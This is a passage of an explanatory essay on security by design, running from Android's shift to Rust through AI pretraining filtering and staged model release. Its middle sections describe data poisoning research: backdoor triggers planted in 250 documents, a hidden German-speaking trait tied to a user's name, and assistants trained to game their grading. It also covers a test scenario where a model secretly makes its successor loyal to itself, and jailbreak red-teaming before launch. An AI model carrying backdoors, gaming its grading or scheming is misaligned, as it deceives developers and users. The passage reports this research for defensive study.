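Google's Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones, provides better evidence, which concerns preventing flaws rather than the cost of repairing them. Around 2019, the Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages (Java, Kotlin and later Rust) and left most of the old C and C++ code in place. The figures below come from Google (2022), Google (2024) and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025).

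| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all reported Android flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
| 2025 | – | Under 20% |

The number fell overall but rose slightly in 2023, when people reported unusually many flaws of all kinds. The share continued to drop that year.

Google says the number could fall so fast, even while most of Android was still in unsafe languages, because most flaws are in new or recently changed code. People gradually find and fix those in older code. If flaws last λ years on average and disappear at a constant rate, the share still present after *t* years is e^(−*t*/λ). With an average of 2.5 years, which is close to what Google observed, about 14% remain after five years, so five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. A team that stops adding memory-safety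 flaws therefore benefits within a few years, without rewriting all its old code.

This explanation gives late work a larger role than the slogan "shift left" suggests. The safer languages prevented new flaws, while ordinary maintenance removed the old ones. That maintenance depends on testers and outside researchers to find flaws and on engineers to release patches.

No version of Android stayed with C and C++ for comparison, so other causes are possible. The team also expanded its fuzzing and introduced a memory allocator (the component that gives programs memory) with extra protection against attacks. Google warned in 2022 that correlation does not necessarily mean causation, but said that other projects had adopted the same tools without seeing a similar change in their flaws.

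A comparison between languages within Android makes coincidence less likely. Vander Stoep, an engineer on the project, counts one potential memory-safety flaw in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. One flaw is too few for a precise estimate, and people have had less time to search the newer Rust code. But at the old rate, five million lines would contain about 5,000 flaws. Even if researchers had found only one in a hundred, they would know of 50.

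The single Rust flaw was a buffer overflow, like the one in the photo app, in a component called CrabbyAVIF. Rust lets programmers suspend some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe", which an operating system needs to work directly with hardware and with code in other languages. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in these sections, including the code that contained the overflow. The protected memory allocator turned the overflow into a crash that an attacker could not exploit, and the team fixed it before public release. Ruling out most flaws of a given kind therefore reduced the need for the older defences but did not eliminate it.

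Safer languages also don't prevent other kinds of mistake, such as giving an app access to the wrong files. Android's total reported flaws stayed at around 20 a month from 2019 to 2022. The counts and the shares in the table imply that flaws unrelated to memory safety roughly doubled, from about 70 in 2019 to about 150 in 2022. Users were still better off, because memory-safety flaws tend to be the most dangerous. In 2022 they made up 36% of all flaws but 86% of those with the highest severity rating.

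All of these counts depend on how hard people look for flaws. Android's November 2026 update fixed more than 200 (Arghire, 2026, *Android’s November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*), though that total may cover more components than Google's earlier monthly figure. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is changing how quickly people find flaws and which types they find. If AI can search old code easily, that code may turn out to contain more undiscovered flaws than the pre-2025 figures implied. That would strengthen the case for projects like the giflib rewrite and weaken Google's argument for leaving old code alone.

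Choosing Rust also seems to have saved work during development. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes of similar size. The team also withdraws medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the programmers write both languages, but they were not assigned to a language at random, and some tasks may suit Rust better. Still, these are recent measurements from a very large project, so they are a better economic argument for early decisions than Boehm's curve.

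### The American pledge

In May 2024, CISA asked software companies to sign a voluntary pledge. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* lists its seven goals:

- wider use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password
- no default passwords
- the elimination of entire categories of flaw
- more customers installing security patches
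- a published policy for outsiders who report flaws
- fuller data in the companies' own reports of flaws
- better information for customers about intrusions

Removing default passwords and whole categories of flaws is security by design in the strict sense. The last four goals mainly help people cope with flaws that have already reached them. Those goals may well be worth having, but progress on them would be weak evidence about whether better design prevents flaws.

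Signatories of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* promise a good-faith effort over one year and should publish any measurable progress. The pledge is not legally binding, and a company that makes no measurable progress is only encouraged to explain its difficulties to CISA. After six months, signatories told The Record that they had made significant improvements. CISA's Jack Cable, who helped lead the programme, said in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that the programme had "exceeded expectations".

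CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to accounts from companies such as Microsoft, Cloudflare and Fortinet. The accounts are useful records of what each company did, but the companies chose what to measure and had an interest in looking good. Those that signed the Secure by Design pledge may already have been planning the changes. To find out whether the pledge made a difference, someone would have to compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign, using the same measures before and after the pledge.

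Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who led the initiative at CISA, helped persuade hundreds of companies to join the pledge, according to *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In November 2026 the two launched their own organisation to continue the work.

### Which argument for early work holds up

A manager who wants money for early security work should therefore leave the hundredfold multiplier out of the request. It may hold for some very large systems, or for flaws that reach customers, but it is not a general law. In small, disciplined projects, the increase before delivery is modest at most. The manager can make a better argument by naming a particular kind of flaw and a design choice that prevents it, as the Android team could do with buffer overflows and Rust. Smith's log messages also support planning logs from the start,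 though they are a single case. For both arguments, the team must know in advance what it wants to prevent or observe. This is harder for AI models, because a memory-safe language or static analysis can improve the training code but cannot rule out dangerous behaviour that the model learns from its data.

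## Which AI risks can be dealt with before or during training?

The Android team could prevent most buffer overflows because programmers know exactly what a buffer overflow is and Rust's protection stays in place as the code grows. AI developers can't count on either advantage. Experiments since 2025 show that they can keep much of the knowledge in a specific area, such as how to modify viruses, out of a model by removing it from the training data. They can also influence how a model tends to behave, though less reliably.

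### What the case for early work assumes

Ee and colleagues suggest several ways to shift left in AI. Developers could write stricter requirements, remove dangerous material from the training data, or look for model designs that are easier to align, which means to make behave as intended. They could also limit a model's uses from the start, so that its risks are easier to predict. The case for such measures assumes three things:

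1. The developer can specify the unwanted property in advance, precisely enough to look for it in a plan or a dataset.
2. Early changes survive later training.
3. Late fixes are shallow or costly.

The last assumption matters as much as the others, because if a developer could cleanly remove any dangerous ability from a finished model, it would do better to train first, see what the model can do, and then remove what is harmful.

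### Requirements and traceability

The DO-178C standard requires engineers who write the most safety-critical aircraft software to show two-way traceability. Every safety requirement must lead to code that carries it out, and every piece of code must lead back to a requirement. Suppose one requirement is that the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, must not open in flight. An engineer traces this requirement to the code that keeps them closed. An engineer who then traces the rest of the code back to the requirements may find a leftover test routine that opens the reversers and that no requirement mentions. The team deletes the routine because it could cause an accident, even if it has never run outside the workshop.

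A neural network can't be traced this way. A developer can write the requirement that a model must not help anyone build a biological weapon, and can list the training examples and tests meant to achieve it. But an algorithm, not a programmer, set the model's billions of weights. They work together to produce each answer, and nobody can reliably identify which ones carry out the requirement. Tracing from the weights back to requirements is even harder, because pre-training rewards a model for learning anything that helps it predict text. Most of what it learns therefore corresponds to no requirement, and nearly the whole model would count as unexplained code under the aviation standard.

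Ee and colleagues accept that the aviation method depends largely on people being able to read the code, and that adapting it to frontier models would take substantial innovation. They suggest learning from the makers of self-driving cars, who have had to work out how to write safety requirements for a car's behaviour. A developer can test a model against such requirements, but the tests cover only the situations someone thought to include.

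### Predicting what a model will learn

A developer also has to foresee a danger to specify it. Ee and colleagues warn that a more powerful model may have dangerous abilities that its developers did not expect from earlier versions. It may also work out harmful answers from harmless material.

Behaviour is also hard to predict. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems could predict how fine-tuning would change a model. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, some harmless and some containing examples of a particular fault. Before and after training, they used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattering users or gaming the measure of success. The AI system making the forecast was given a sample of the data but not the results, and estimated the chance that each kind of misbehaviour would clearly increase.

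On a test set in which half the cases showed an increase, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, about the same as chance. The team then built a forecaster that combines four signals: two ratings by an AI system, of how consistently and how broadly the data encourage bad behaviour; how common that kind of misbehaviour is after fine-tuning in general; and how prone the model was to it beforehand. This forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on models more capable than any it had learned from. That makes it a useful warning sign, but it is still wrong in about three cases in ten, and the datasets were tiny compared with those used for pre-training.

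Knowledge is easier to specify than behaviour, because detailed facts about a virus mostly appear in documents about viruses. A developer can search for those documents and leave them out of the training data.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on biology that could help someone develop a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data. The filter first searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. In the fuller version of the filter, a small language model was then used to choose which of the remaining documents to remove. This step took less than 1%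 of the computation used for training.

The team measured the result with a public test of harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing should score 25%, but a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest one. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also made a second version in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

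The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps, or rounds of adjustments to the weights. Attackers could usually undo safeguards from earlier work, which were added after pre-training, within a few hundred steps. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, a late safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material, but it did not restore the knowledge that filtering had removed.

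For this kind of knowledge, then, early changes are harder to undo than late fixes. According to earlier research cited by O'Brien and colleagues, this is because fine-tuning tends to hide a model's underlying abilities with shallow changes rather than remove them, so a little more fine-tuning can bring them back.

Filtering whole documents is crude, however. If an article on farming contains one sentence about food poisoning, the filter must either remove the article or keep the sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead hid individual tokens and let the model learn from the rest. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

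The largest model trained with hidden tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the largest model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for frontier developers. But the largest model in K2-Horizon, a family whose training the K2 Team documented, has about 200 times as many weights as the largest model in this experiment.

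Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make each model match an unfiltered one. The attacker needed 13 times as much text for the model with hidden tokens as for the unlearned model, but only 1.5 times as much for the model with whole-document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for whole-document filtering, perhaps because they deliberately filtered too much and removed over 8% of the pre-training documents. Acting early therefore does not guarantee a durable result, which also depends on how thorough the filter is.

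Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and trained a medium-sized model from scratch. The model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. The team did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

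The same experiment shows that choosing a filter is hard. The team tested six ways of recognising harmful text on AI-written documents, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, performed best. But when the team added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model's score for harmful knowledge rose slightly. The team suspects that the real documents differed too much from the AI-written ones. A developer who relied on the first test would have discovered the problem only after training a model.

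### What a filter leaves in place

A model whose training data excluded information about a virus can still use that information if it appears in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the summary, the models trained on filtered data answered well, as did the model trained on unfiltered data. This matters for AI agents that can search the web for the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person could run the same search, so the model may add little. That argument is weaker if the model can also explain the results to someone who would not have understood them.

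Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, so it helped where filtering had fallen short. But none of the defences, alone or together, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the information in the prompt.

Filtering also seems to work less well against harmful behaviour than against harmful knowledge. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered out unsafe text because they considered unsafe patterns hard to remove once a model had learned them. They also rewrote unsafe documents as safer ones and added examples of refusal. In their experiments and those of another group, removing harmful text sometimes left a model easier to trick, even after the same safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better against knowledge because explaining how to alter a virus requires precise facts found in few documents,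 while being abusive or going along with a harmful request does not. A model may also have to understand such behaviour to avoid it.

This is still a hypothesis, but Rathi and Radford's work is consistent with it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the model that had never seen medical tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. It only had to tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. Abuse is harder for a model to recognise because abusive text consists mostly of familiar words.

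### Shaping behaviour during pre-training

If removing bad examples is not enough, a developer can add good ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that pre-training data includes a great deal of text about AI, from science fiction to safety research. Much of it describes AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that later has to act as an AI assistant may draw on those descriptions.

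The team compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights. The first learned from ordinary data and the second from data without most of the discussion of AI. The third learned from ordinary data plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly when much was at stake. The fourth learned from a similar mix, but its artificial documents showed AI systems behaving well. The team then asked the models 4,174 questions that each offered two actions. In one, the model must design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, the one that goes against its developers' intentions.

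| Training data | Scenarios that the artificial documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The last column matters more, because the model had seen no artificial documents written for those questions. The good examples worked there too, so the model had learned more than a set of answers.

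All four models then went through the same post-training, and the benefit of the good examples persisted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. The model that had seen extra bad examples also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, although a developer would expect the opposite. One possible reason is that post-training can more easily correct a behaviour that the model already represents clearly.

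Adding the good examples late worked almost as well as adding them from the start. In one version, the team added them only after the main training, in a further billion tokens, and the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training. The figure was 13.2% when the team spread about ten times as many good examples over the whole of pre-training. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without retraining a model from scratch.

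Tice and colleagues tested their models on choosing between two written actions, which is much simpler than acting over a long task. They trained each version only once, and their post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that frontier developers now use. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general.

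*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that such effects are less durable. Mid-training takes place between pre-training and post-training and uses selected material. It improved the model's behaviour under favourable conditions, but small amounts of conflicting data later on could override what the model had learned. The training also carried over inconsistently to behaviour it had not demonstrated, which is where developers need it most. Most of the experiments used one simple scenario.

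Researchers disagree about how early to begin and what to add. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes inserting short reflections on safety throughout the pre-training text, because safe data alone will not, it argues, produce deep alignment. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) starts later and teaches safety together with general reasoning, using documents written by the model itself. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) aims for alignment "from token zero" and cites evidence that earlier safety measures produce more robust models. Tice and colleagues found a small difference between adding examples early and adding them late, which suggests that the advantage of starting early may not always justify a new pre-training run.

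### Poisoned training data

Attackers often use data poisoning to create a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular word or phrase, the trigger, appears in the prompt. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so they can easily miss the backdoor.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the training data. This would make the largest models the hardest to poison, because even a small percentage of their data is a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

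Poisoning worked with 250 documents for every size of model tested, but not with 100. The largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens. An attacker who can publish web pages that end up in a training set could plausibly produce 250 documents. As training sets grow, developers have more data to check, while an attacker still needs about the same number of documents.

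A model that produces gibberish is mostly a nuisance, but Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the total number of training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. In another experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive a developer's full safety training, so they have not shown that 250 poisoned documents would compromise a finished commercial product.

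In those experiments, clean data did little to dilute the poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can even make the poison work. They told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model's output can carry traces of its instructions that another copy of the same model picks up in training. A second copy, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The team then repeated the training but added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users. The new model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps did not have this effect.

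This is probably because the name Michael and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so training can link German to either. It tends to link German to the task, which makes up most of each example. The German then stays hidden in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. The clean lists contain the same task without the German, so only the name predicts it.

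Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. The share of the hidden trait that appears when an ordinary prompt contains the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises *L* to 0.76, whereas adding 100,000 unrelated examples (*q* = 0) leaves it unchanged. The team chose these constants for illustration, so the formula is not confirmed just because 0.76 is close to the measured 72%. The formula also does not explain why a very large number of poisoned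 examples sometimes works without any clean data.

The effect also occurs with harmful traits, not just harmless ones such as speaking German. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant gaming the way its work was graded, each with an instruction that invited this. Training on these examples alone had little effect. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the examples were of this kind and the rest were normal answers to similar tasks, the share of misaligned answers under the instruction rose to 15.7%. With normal instructions, it stayed close to its original level, so a tester who didn't use the special instruction would have seen nothing wrong.

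Clarke and colleagues worked with small models and did not test pre-training, but their results suggest that datasets that are harmless separately could be harmful when combined. A company that checks each supplier's data separately and then combines whatever passes could therefore miss the problem. It would have to test a model trained on the actual mixture, and test again whenever the mixture changed. Removing names, tags and other marks that distinguish the sources might also help, although the team has not tried it. The records of data sources that ETSI requires would not reveal a dangerous combination in advance.

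Even when nobody overlooks a step, screening can miss training data that makes a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. But better screens are possible. When Chen and colleagues gave an AI classifier the signals from their forecasting system, it caught harmful examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had missed. Removing the flagged examples from a real dataset usually improved the trained models' answers to multiple-choice questions but made little difference in a broader test of their behaviour.

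### What early measures cost

Dangerous knowledge is often closely related to useful knowledge, so filtering out one can remove some of the other. In Anthropic's filtering experiment, the main loss from overly strict filters was in ordinary chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford's models lost a little knowledge of biology along with medicine, even though hiding individual tokens did less damage than removing whole documents. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on standard tests but warn that removing so much data may have effects those tests don't measure.

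Adding material can also weaken a model's abilities. Tice and colleagues' good examples lowered the average score on seven tests of ability by two to four percentage points, and some individual scores changed more. When the team spread the examples over the whole of pre-training, the score for everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%. The team could not afford to repeat each run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

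The other main drawback of filtering is that a training run is expensive to repeat. Each of these models took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a specialised AI chip, and they are far smaller than frontier models. If a developer discovers after training that the filter missed a topic, it can train again or fall back on the shallow late fixes that it had hoped to avoid. If the filter removed too much, the developer can try to teach the model the missing material later, but a filter that makes this harder for attackers will also slow down the developer. Attacks need much less computing than training. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, although an attacker would also need suitable text, and the dataset and test that they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

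Developers can reduce the risk of an expensive mistake by trying a filter on small models first, as Rathi and Radford did, or by adding good examples near the end of pre-training. Anthropic has worked on a way to confine dangerous knowledge to part of a model's weights during training, so that the developer can easily remove it afterwards. The developer could then wait until after training to decide what the model should know, and could produce versions with and without the knowledge from a single training run.

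### Which risks suit early treatment

The risks best dealt with before or during training are those that depend on precise, specialised knowledge that few legitimate users need, such as how to make a virus more infectious. Filtering this knowledge out of the training data is especially valuable for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall copies or stop users from removing guardrails. Even then, filtering only makes it harder for outsiders to fine-tune the knowledge back in.

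Developers also need to check for data poisoning early, but an early check cannot rule it out, because a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model and the effect of one dataset can depend on another. They still have to look for backdoors in the trained model.

Deception and gaming tests are less suited to being dealt with this early. Examples of good behavior before post-training seem to give a model a better start, but later data can override them, and nobody can yet reliably predict which data will do so. A developer who relied only on early measures would have no way to notice that they had failed.

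Measures taken before or during training do little about risks that arise only when people use the system. A clean training set does not stop an attacker from hiding instructions in an email that an assistant will read, or a user from pasting in a dangerous document. Developers also cannot filter out an ability they did not foresee.

Knowledge that helps both doctors and poisoners is a harder case, because removing it would also make the model less useful to doctors. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave such knowledge out of the training data and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only for trusted users. The training data would then be safe for everyone, but the company would still have to decide which users to trust.

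## What has to be decided when a model is released?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model at all, which users to trust with it, which functions to include and whether to publish the weights. Lifecycle models treat these as separate decisions because a developer can learn from a small step before taking a larger one. A model that is too dangerous for the general public may be safe enough for 50 hospitals under contract, and the problems those hospitals report can change what the developer later offers to everyone else.

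### The decisions and the evidence for them

The decision whether to release a model at all, often called the go/no-go decision, depends on two kinds of evidence. Tests without safeguards show how much harm the model could do at worst, and tests of the finished product show how well the safeguards prevent it. For its 5.1 models, Anthropic used Mythos to measure underlying ability and Fable to measure what an ordinary user would experience. The company's leadership usually makes the decision, sometimes with advice from outside evaluators. Staff may already have been using the model for weeks, and they may continue to use it even if the company decides not to release it.

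To decide who gets access to a model, a developer needs to know what each group of users could do with it, how much they would benefit, and whether the developer can verify who they are. A power company's security team has good reason to search the company's software for flaws, and the developer can confirm that the team exists. It can't verify millions of individual subscribers in the same way. If users have to apply for access, the staff who vet them keep making this decision long after the launch.

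A model's functions need their own tests, because a model that can only answer questions is less dangerous than the same model with web access and permission to run code. The developer decides what its own product can do, and a deployer, such as the bank with its customer assistant, decides what to connect the model to. A developer can also limit functions instead of limiting who uses the model. Anthropic lets only vetted users work with Mythos 5.1 directly, but every large business customer can use Claude Security, which uses the model to scan code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs for a person to review.

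Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, and it requires the strongest evidence. The developer has to assume that someone will remove the guardrails and fine-tune the model, so it needs to run such attacks itself, as O'Brien and colleagues did on their filtered models. It also has to guess what people will be able to do with the model in a few years, with better tools.

### A flaw found after 30 days

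Suppose a researcher finds, 30 days after a release, a prompt that makes the model write working attacks on the software that controls water treatment plants. The developer's options depend mainly on where the model runs.

| Response | Model on the developer's servers | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Find out who has used the flaw | Search the stored conversations | Not possible, because the conversations are on other people's computers |
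| Block the prompt | Add a filter that covers all users at once | Publish a filter, which attackers will not install |
| Switch off a function | Possible for everyone or for some users | Not possible |
| Retrain the model | Replace the old version | Publish a new version, while the old one still works |
| Withdraw the model | Possible within hours | Remove the official download, while copies remain |
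| Warn the water companies | Possible | Possible, and probably the most useful step left |

If the developer takes three days to fix the hosted model, attackers have 33 days to use the flaw. If people keep using the public version for two years, attackers have 730 days, about 22 times as long.

A hosted release is only partly reversible. The developer cannot recall attack code that users have already received, and it loses control of the model if someone steals the weights. It can search only the conversations it has kept. Anthropic stores all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days and then deletes almost all of it. Under that rule, the developer in the example could barely search back to launch day, and if the researcher had found the flaw on day 60, half of the conversations would be gone.

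Many people want public weights because the developer has no control over them. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to anyone, researchers can study it in detail, and no company can suddenly change it. A developer can still offer these benefits at lower risk by hosting the model first and publishing the weights later. Two months of hosting would have been long enough to find the flaw in the example, but would have missed a flaw that takes three months to find.

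### Capability thresholds

Companies try to settle part of the go/no-go decision in advance with safety frameworks. These frameworks describe dangerous abilities a model might acquire, called capability thresholds, and specify the safeguards the company needs once a model has them. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability. For "Critical" capability, it also requires them during development.

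Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose current version, 3.4, has been in force since 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). The policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, though not with certainty, that the 5.1 models had passed CB-1 but not CB-2, and it gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

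The tests behind such a judgement do not produce a simple pass or fail. In an exercise with Mythos 5.2, 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of the 16 in another said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it. The equivalent estimate for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but wanted to know what result would have led to the opposite conclusion.

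Without an answer to that question, a threshold determines what the company has to consider but not what it will decide. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged a similar difficulty in February, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. It said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The disagreement was sharper by November, when Mowshowitz rejected the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered a threshold concerning AI's contribution to AI research. He cited an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

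### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

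The company gave competition as a main reason. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. One executive, quoted by Semafor, saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". On this view, if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful company will be the first to offer the dangerous ability.

This argument is strongest when competitors are close behind and have worse safeguards. But every leading company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, nobody pauses. A promise to pause also matters most when competition is intense, because that is when a company has the most to lose by keeping it.

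Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the promise with a public list of safety goals, regular reports on the risk from the company's models, and outside review of those reports. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. This gives outsiders much less leverage than a commitment would, because if the company chooses not to pause, they can argue only that its judgement was poor, not that it broke a promise. Anthropic did hold back a model after the policy changed, giving Claude Mythos Preview to only a small group of organisations in April 2026, but this was a restriction on release and not a pause in development.

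### What the EU code requires before release

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, brings back part of what Anthropic removed. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter is for developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Before releasing such a model, a signatory has to do the following:

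- write a safety framework that sets out in advance which risks it would accept, and why
- assess at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people
- test the model, and have independent evaluators test it too, unless it is at least as safe as a model already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified
- put in place safeguards against misuse and protection for the weights
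- decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable, with a margin for error, and go ahead only if they are
- explain this decision in a report to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, although the full report may follow up to 15 working days later if the company provides an interim one

If the risks are not acceptable, the company has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withhold it. The code mentions staged access as a possible safeguard, such as starting with vetted users or not publishing the weights at first.

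The EU code requires the explicit release decision that the ETSI standard lacks. The code applies to Anthropic, which keeps a separate compliance framework for it and for California's law on frontier AI. Anthropic no longer promises in its own policy to pause, but it has agreed under the code to release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This protection is limited because each company writes its own criteria and does not need the AI Office's approval before a launch. But the company has to justify those criteria to a regulator, and it cannot remove the duty just by revising its own policy.

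### Fable and Mythos: one model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic's 2026 releases are a detailed example of staged deployment. They began with a small group of organisations and reached the general public two months later.

| Date | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | A few organisations that defend computer networks or maintain critical software |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public |
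| 9 June | Mythos 5 | The organisations that already had Mythos Preview |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | The public; vetted people and organisations |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | The public; organisations accepted for work in cybersecurity or biomedicine |

Like the 5.1 pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one model with different filters. The filters were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and answer. If a user asked Fable 5 to break into a company's network, a classifier would recognise the request as a cyberattack, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead, and the user would be told about the switch. The classifiers also covered most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of sessions never triggered a switch.

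Anthropic could lift these safeguards one field at a time. Cybersecurity partners received Mythos 5 without the restrictions on hacking. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists that lifted the restrictions on biology but kept those on hacking. Biologists don't need to attack networks, so this arrangement gives each group only the abilities Anthropic has vetted it to use.

Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. One testing partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plain and disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and it complied with none of them. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial round of tests. Anthropic went ahead, reasoning that nobody can rule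 out such techniques completely and that its aim was to make them slow and expensive enough to catch.

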